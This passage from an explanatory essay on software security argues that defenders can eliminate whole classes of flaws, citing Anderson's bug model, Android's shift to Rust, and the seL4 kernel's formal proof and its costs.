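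A defender can leave the race by making a type of flaw impossible. Anderson suggested in 2001 that if half of the critical bugs were of one kind, a new compiler might remove them all. Around 70 per cent of the serious flaws in large programs written in C and C++ are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors, mostly because their compilers reject code that could make them.

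The benefit of removing flaws depends on how the remaining ones are spread. In Anderson's example, removing 70 per cent of the bugs would cut Paddy's finds from one a year to about one every three years. The gain is much greater if flaws continue into ever rarer bands. Removing 70 per cent of the flaws in every band then raises the effort an attacker needs to expect one missed flaw from nine times the defender's to about 2,150 times.

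Google's experience with Android suggests that the change need not be ruinously expensive. Google left most of the old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust. Memory flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google's Jeff Vander Stoep reported one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Reviewers also spent about a quarter less time on changes in Rust. But programmers have to learn the language, and old code stays vulnerable until someone fixes or replaces it. Rust also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user has permission.

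Formal proof can rule out many more mistakes. The programmer states precisely what the program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this for an operating system's kernel, the core that controls everything else. Designing and writing the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. The team estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take about six.

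At that rate, proving the 35 million lines of Windows 2000 correct would take about 24,000 person-years, and probably more, since proofs tend to grow faster than the programs they cover. For now, that favours proving only a small core and confining everything else, which was another of Anderson's escapes. AI models can already write long computer-checked proofs, so the labour is likely to become cheaper. But somebody still has to decide what to prove, and a proof's guarantees hold only if its assumptions are true. The proof for seL4 assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 researchers showed that most modern processors could leak data from one program to another, and operating system makers had to add workarounds that slowed computers down.
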